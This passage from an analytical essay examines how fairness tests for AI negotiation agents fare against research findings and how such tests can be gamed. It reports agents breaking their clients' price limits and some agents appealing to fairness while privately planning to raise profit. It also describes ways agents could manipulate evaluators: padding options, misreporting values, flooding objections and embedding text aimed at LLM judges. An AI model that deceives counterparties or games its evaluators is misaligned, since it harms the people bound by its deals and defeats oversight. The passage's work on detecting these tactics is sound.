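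They also counted how many efficient deals split the gain fairly evenly. They multiplied the two sides' shares of the largest possible gain, which gives 0.25 when each side gets half, and required at least 0.20. This standard is generous, since a 72 to 28 split passes. Even so, no more than 8.9% of any model's deals were both efficient and fairly even. The figure was a little over 8% for both Claude and GPT-5.4, so more than half of Claude's efficient deals failed the evenness standard.

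On payoffs alone, no contract test would choose a deal that both sides could improve on, so nearly four-fifths of Claude's deals fail before the question of a fair split comes up, although they pass the bare check that each party gains. (In markets with several buyers or sellers, part of the shortfall may come from the wrong pair trading.)

The choice of formula made little difference when comparing models. The scores below are averages over all 160 tasks, with failed deals counted as zero.

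| | Product of shares (max. 0.25) | Sum of shares (max. 1) | Smaller share (max. 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 |

The models rank in the same order in each column, except for the last two, which nearly tie on two of the measures. A company picking an agent could use any of these formulas, but they can disagree about a single deal, and a person bound by that deal would care about the disagreement.

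Liu and colleagues also ran a small safety probe. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but put an extreme clause in the text of its message, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent frozen for life. The structured form that the agents filled in had no field for such a clause, so a program that read only the form would have scored this as an excellent deal for the seller. The clause easily fails the rejection test, since any seller has reason to reject a principle that lets buyers bind them in this way.

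GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, acting as sellers, consistently spotted the clauses and refused. This is encouraging, but the clauses were blatant. The probe doesn't show how often agents would accept a refund period that was only a few months too long.

### Deals that were worse than no deal

In two other experiments, agents made deals that fail even the first step of the mutual-advantage test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models, all now old, haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. They told seller agents never to go below the wholesale cost and buyer agents never to exceed a budget, which ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both limits, so the agents should have walked away.

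The agents didn't always keep to their clients' limits. Across all the budgets, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. Some buyer agents even paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Those deals were within budget, but the clients would have been better off buying at the list price.

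Zhu and colleagues also measured what a weaker agent costs its user. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, and they replaced one side with a weaker model. Weak buyers paid about 2% more. Weak sellers got 9.5% less on average, and 14.1% less with GPT-3.5. The percentage loss of profit would be much larger than these changes in price. If an item costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 94, a 14.1% lower price is about 81, which leaves almost no profit. The percentages come from only 39 negotiations, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the results.

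In Liang and Xu's experiment, a buyer who knew more than the seller about likely demand negotiated the quantity and total payment for a shipment. Neither side earned anything without a deal, so any deal that gave either side a negative expected profit failed the first step. The agents had the profit formulas and instructions to refuse such deals. When models bargained with copies of themselves, 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier still ended in such a deal, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the flagship tier.

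Almost all the failures came from two models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Buyers accepted losing deals more often than sellers, probably because a buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking both sides' profits before a weak model's deal takes effect. The check is simple arithmetic, so there is little reason to leave it out.

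If nobody made the check, the client of a careless agent may ask to be released from the deal. If the other side has already shipped the goods, it can answer, like the widget supplier, that it relied on the acceptance. That answer is much weaker an hour after the deal, when the other side would lose only a profit it gained through an arithmetic mistake. A principle that allowed quick cancellation of deals below cost would therefore be hard to reject.

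### What each test needs to know

No study recorded everything that a tester would want.

| Data | Anthropic | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each side has without a deal | Stated price limits | Exact | Estimated cost, buyer's budget | Zero for both |
| Value of other possible deals | Only from stated limits | Exact | Seller's side only | Exact |
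| Result with a different agent | Yes | Only with both sides changed | Yes | Yes |
| What the agents said | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the clients thought | Survey | No clients | No clients | No clients |
| Effects on outsiders | No | No | No | No |

The mutual-advantage test needs the first two rows of the table. Zhu and colleagues had a language model estimate the wholesale costs, so their count of sales below cost depends on how accurate those estimates are. They recorded the buyers' budgets but not what the goods were worth to them, and a buyer with a budget of $1,000 can still pay $900 for something worth $800 to them. To check whether people keep their deals, a tester would also need records of what happened after the deals were made. Only Project Deal produced deals that people could keep or break, and its participants were colleagues who met in person to exchange their goods.

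To apply the veil test, an evaluator needs to know the payoffs of everyone the rule covers. If the rule is about who gets which agent, the evaluator also needs to know how the same person would fare with a different agent. Project Deal is the best model for this because it changed the agents while keeping the clients and their goods the same. A platform could run a similar comparison by replaying a sample of its deals in simulation with the agents swapped.

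The tester needs to know what people knew and how much a loss would hurt them to apply the rejection test. The agents' messages are useful but can mislead. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify the negotiations and found that some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while privately planning to increase their own profit. A tester who read only the messages might think those agents were dealing fairly, so the log should include their private reasoning where the provider makes it available.

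None of these studies measured how the deals affected people outside them. In AgenticPay, a landlord and tenant could both get full marks for agreeing on terms that kept the neighbours awake every night.

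## How the tests are gamed and how they fail

Project Deal's participants had little reason to mislead a tester, because no deal depended on a test. But on a platform that uses tests to approve or block deals, agents gain when their clients' preferred deals pass, and an agent that can resubmit a deal with small changes will soon find out which inputs affect the result.

### A proposal that is meant to lose

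In the rejection test, adding Option 4 changed the winner from Option 3 to Option 1 when the tester counted D and divided each loss by what the person had left. A's agent can exploit this by proposing Option 4, even though nobody else wants it.

| Largest complaint | Without Option 4 | With Option 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Option 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Option 3 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| Option 4 | – | 5.80 |

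Option 4 comes last but still earns A's client an extra 54 a week, 90 instead of 36. If the tester uses the raw loss instead, Option 4 ties with Option 1, since the largest loss under each is 30. One more unit for A's client would make Option 4 the outright winner, even though C's client would do better with no deal.

A tester can detect this kind of padding by removing each losing option in turn and rerunning the test. Here, only removing Option 4 changes the winner. The check takes only a few extra runs, but it also flags honest proposals, so the tester still has to ask whether the agent that proposed the option could have expected the others to accept it.

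Discarding every option that leaves a client below its no-agreement point, before measuring anything, would not reliably stop this manipulation. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a similar safeguard in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A's agent can get around it if it finds a timetable that gives its client 103 and the other two clients 11 each. Every client gains, so the option stays and Option 1 wins again. C's agent could restore Option 3 with an equally frivolous proposal worth 35 to its own client, and A's agent could then respond with one worth even more to A. The result would favor whoever made the last proposal, and D has no agent to make one.

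The tester could switch to a formula that losing options can't affect, such as maximin or the Nash product, but that gives up the comparison with what each person could have had, which is the reason for measuring losses. Or the depot could draw up the list of timetables itself. A list of every possible timetable would include the extreme ones, so someone at the depot would have to decide which are worth considering. That is a moral judgement, and it is better to make it openly than to leave it to A's agent.

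### Values that only the client knows

A's agent doesn't need a fourth option if the tester accepts its reported values for the first three. Suppose it reports that Options 2 and 3 are worth 11 a week to its client, instead of 50 and 36, while everyone else is honest. Option 1 then has the largest Nash product, 4,800 against 700 and 624. It also ranks first on relative concession, maximin and the proportional complaint measure. A guaranteed minimum of 20 doesn't select Option 1, but only because no option now meets that minimum.

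Lying about money is risky when there are invoices, so an agent may prefer to lie about its client's attitude to risk. Nash's formula gives a party less the more cautious it is, because a cautious party values the first part of any gain most. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the EU wants low. If neither is cautious, their payoffs are t and 1 − t, and the product of their payoffs is largest at a tariff of 0.5. If the candidate is cautious and its payoff is √t, the product is largest at one third.

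| Tariff under Nash's formula | EU reports no caution | EU reports caution |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports no caution | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Candidate reports caution | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The candidate does better by hiding its caution whatever the EU reports, and the EU has the same incentive. Kıbrıs credits Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) with the general result that, under Nash's formula, each party does best to report the least cautious version of its preferences, whatever the other does. When the parties are dividing a single good, both do this and each gets half.

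That isn't a bad outcome, but it depends on both parties lying. An honest, cautious party facing a liar gets a third. The tester can protect the honest party by treating everybody as indifferent to risk, which gives the same equal split without the lies. In the rejection test the same remedy would be harmful, because C's client could no longer point out that 12 a week would put it out of business.

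With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel 1981) studies two people who report their preferences strategically to a bargaining formula. For a class of formulas that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, one stable result is roughly what the two would reach if they bought the goods at market prices with equal budgets. This is reassuring about the division, but a tester's choice between the two formulas may matter less, since the same result is stable under both.

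Such lying can also lead to worse outcomes. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that they may not even be Pareto efficient. He suggests that a planner could allow only linear reports, in which every unit of a good counts the same. When people exchange private goods, this restriction leads to the market-like outcomes, although with more than two people he needs a further assumption about their preferences. For shared goods, such as a resurfaced depot yard, it can fail to do so even with two people. Linear reports also prevent C's client from saying that its first slot matters far more than its tenth.

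The program that weighs arguments for home assistants has a similar weakness, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit. In the smoking example, the partner could overturn the verdict by raising the weight on autonomy from 2 to 4. If the smoker expects this and both choose the highest weight, the program can't decide. Testers should suspect this kind of exaggeration when most reported weights are bunched at the top of the scale.

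A sudden jump in reported payoffs is a warning sign. It would be odd for A's client to lose 79 of its 90 a week because a few vans load an hour later. One remedy is to hold clients to their reports. If A's client claims that its slots under Option 3 are worth 11, the depot could let another client buy them for 12. A client that had lied would lose slots worth 36, but so would one that had honestly guessed too low. A rich company could also use the rule to buy out a small one.

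### Why honest reports cost money

A proof shows that no procedure for a simple sale can get both sides to reveal their true values without giving something up, such as some worthwhile trades. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

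Neither trader has a reason to name their true value. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium, taken from earlier work, in which the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus $25 and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33. If the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about $52 and the buyer offers about $48, so there is no sale, though any price between $40 and $60 would have benefited both. They trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. In this equilibrium, about 44% of the worthwhile trades don't happen, and the traders lose about 16% of the total gains.

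Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule can do better on average in this example. Their general theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that their possible ranges overlap, that neither party is averse to risk, and that either can walk away. Under those conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the item sells exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider contributes money.

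If the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, neither person's report affects their own price, so both can safely be honest. But in the example the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so someone else has to provide a $20 subsidy. Averaged over all possible pairs, including those who don't trade, the subsidy is about $16.67, which equals the average gain from trade.

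The same problem arises with a mediator. Both parties could report their values to a program that works out what each would have bid and applies the same rule, and neither would have a reason to lie. But the program would have to block the sale between the $40 seller and the $60 buyer, even though their reports would show that both would gain. If it allowed such sales, people would start misreporting their values. Traders do even worse on a platform that keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. In this example, the platform's most profitable rule allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50.

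Any test that relies on honest reports is therefore limited. A tester who sees only the two bids, $52 and $48, would conclude that no deal was possible. A tester who later learns the true values might call the agents incompetent, though they may have played as well as anyone could. The agents in Liu and colleagues' simulated negotiations also had hidden values, which may explain part of the shortfall found there. The tester could read each client's limits in its agent's instructions, but clients who knew this would start to misstate them there too.

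The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse. Gresik and Satterthwaite's *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* proves that the losses under the best procedures shrink as the number of traders grows. That is a good reason to put agents into a shared market where one exists, but a depot with three clients can't recruit more.

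### Judges that are not independent

Some of the software's inputs come from language models, which may have no stake in the deal but still make errors. Most of the evidence is about a simpler task than judging complaints, which is choosing the better of two answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 do this for 500 prompts and then repeated the run without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual results changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Most of these changes cancelled out, with 56 results moving towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs. A platform whose judge approves 80% of deals every week could therefore be approving different deals each time.

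The changes were concentrated in close cases, which are the main cases where contract tests need a judge. When the judge had originally called a tie, 43% of results changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. Asking several times and reporting how often the verdict changes is an easy remedy, but it measures only noise, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. When Yorke told the judge to give a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of results changed on a rerun, but 41.6% differed from the results under the standard instructions, mostly because the judge called many more ties.

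The wording of a request can also change a judge's verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 judges on 880 items, agreement fell on all four tasks when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning, even after they allowed for each judge's disagreement with itself. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that a second, equivalent prompt changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases, though that sample is very small.

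Worse, the judge may not be applying the test at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion and left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of cases with answers from Meta's LLaMA. A tester can run the same check by telling the judge to approve exactly the deals that someone could reasonably reject. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge is probably responding to the tone of the case.

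LLM judges may also treat their own writing differently from other models'. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, matched answers of nearly equal quality and counted how often each of 20 models picked its own in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Judges may also favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models showed a preference for other Qwen models in 9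 of 12 comparisons.

At the depot, D might write a clumsy letter about the vans while a model writes the objections of A's client. If the same model then judges both, it may favour or penalise the polished text, and the tester won't know which without measuring. The problem is worse when one model plays every standpoint. It may support Option 1 from all four, but that is still only one opinion. If the model lacks the information that a bakery takes its deliveries before dawn, that fact won't come up in the simulated discussion. Any leaning towards one moral theory, such as those found with *MOREBENCH*, would also be the same for every client it played.

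Some remedies cost little. The software can rewrite all the objections in one format before judging them, and hide which agent proposed which option. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on five separate qualities and go by the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, leaving about two-thirds of it. A second judge from another company is a stronger check, but it costs more. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.3% of results changed, though the overall score hardly moved. If judges disagreed that often about deals, and people spent five minutes reviewing each disagreement, a platform with 10,000 deals a day would need about 320 hours of human review a day. It makes more sense to use the second judge only on close cases, and to let the real client or neighbour correct the objections written on their behalf.

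### Objections by the thousand

An agent can write ten thousand objections to Option 3 in a few minutes. If the software counts objections, or adds up their strengths, A's client will defeat any timetable it dislikes. Even a reader who isn't counting may mistake a long list for a strong case. The harder version of *MOREBENCH* corrects for length by scaling scores, so a model whose answers average 2,000 characters keeps only half its score. A similar correction for objections would penalise a neighbour who explained an objection at length.

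Comparing complaints one against one removes most of the advantage of sending many. If ten thousand messages each contain the complaint that A's client would lose 54 a week, the strongest complaint is still a loss of 54, and D's single complaint has to be compared only with that. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' program already compares complaints this way.

But submitting many objections can still help when the judge makes mistakes, because only the strongest one has to succeed. Suppose a judge wrongly rates a trivial objection as severe one time in a hundred. An agent that submits a hundred versions has a 63% chance that at least one is rated severe. Each version could also contain text aimed at the judge, much as the buyers' messages in AgenticPay contained hidden clauses. A burst of near-identical objections with widely varying ratings is a fairly clear sign of this tactic.

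The software can group objections by standpoint and by ground, keep one from each group, and rate it several times, using the middle rating instead of the highest. But grouping can hide a real complaint. "Vans block the door" could cover both a shop that loses an hour's trade and a customer in a wheelchair who can't get in, and the second objection is much harder to answer.

Some contractualists do let numbers break ties, or let people add up complaints that are strong enough to be relevant. Under those versions of the test, the software has to count people instead of messages. Otherwise, four hundred messages from A's agent, all sent for one client, would count as much as complaints from four hundred overcharged shoppers. The software therefore has to check who is behind each objection. The easiest way is to accept objections only from registered accounts, but that would exclude D, who has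 no account because D's shop has never used the platform.
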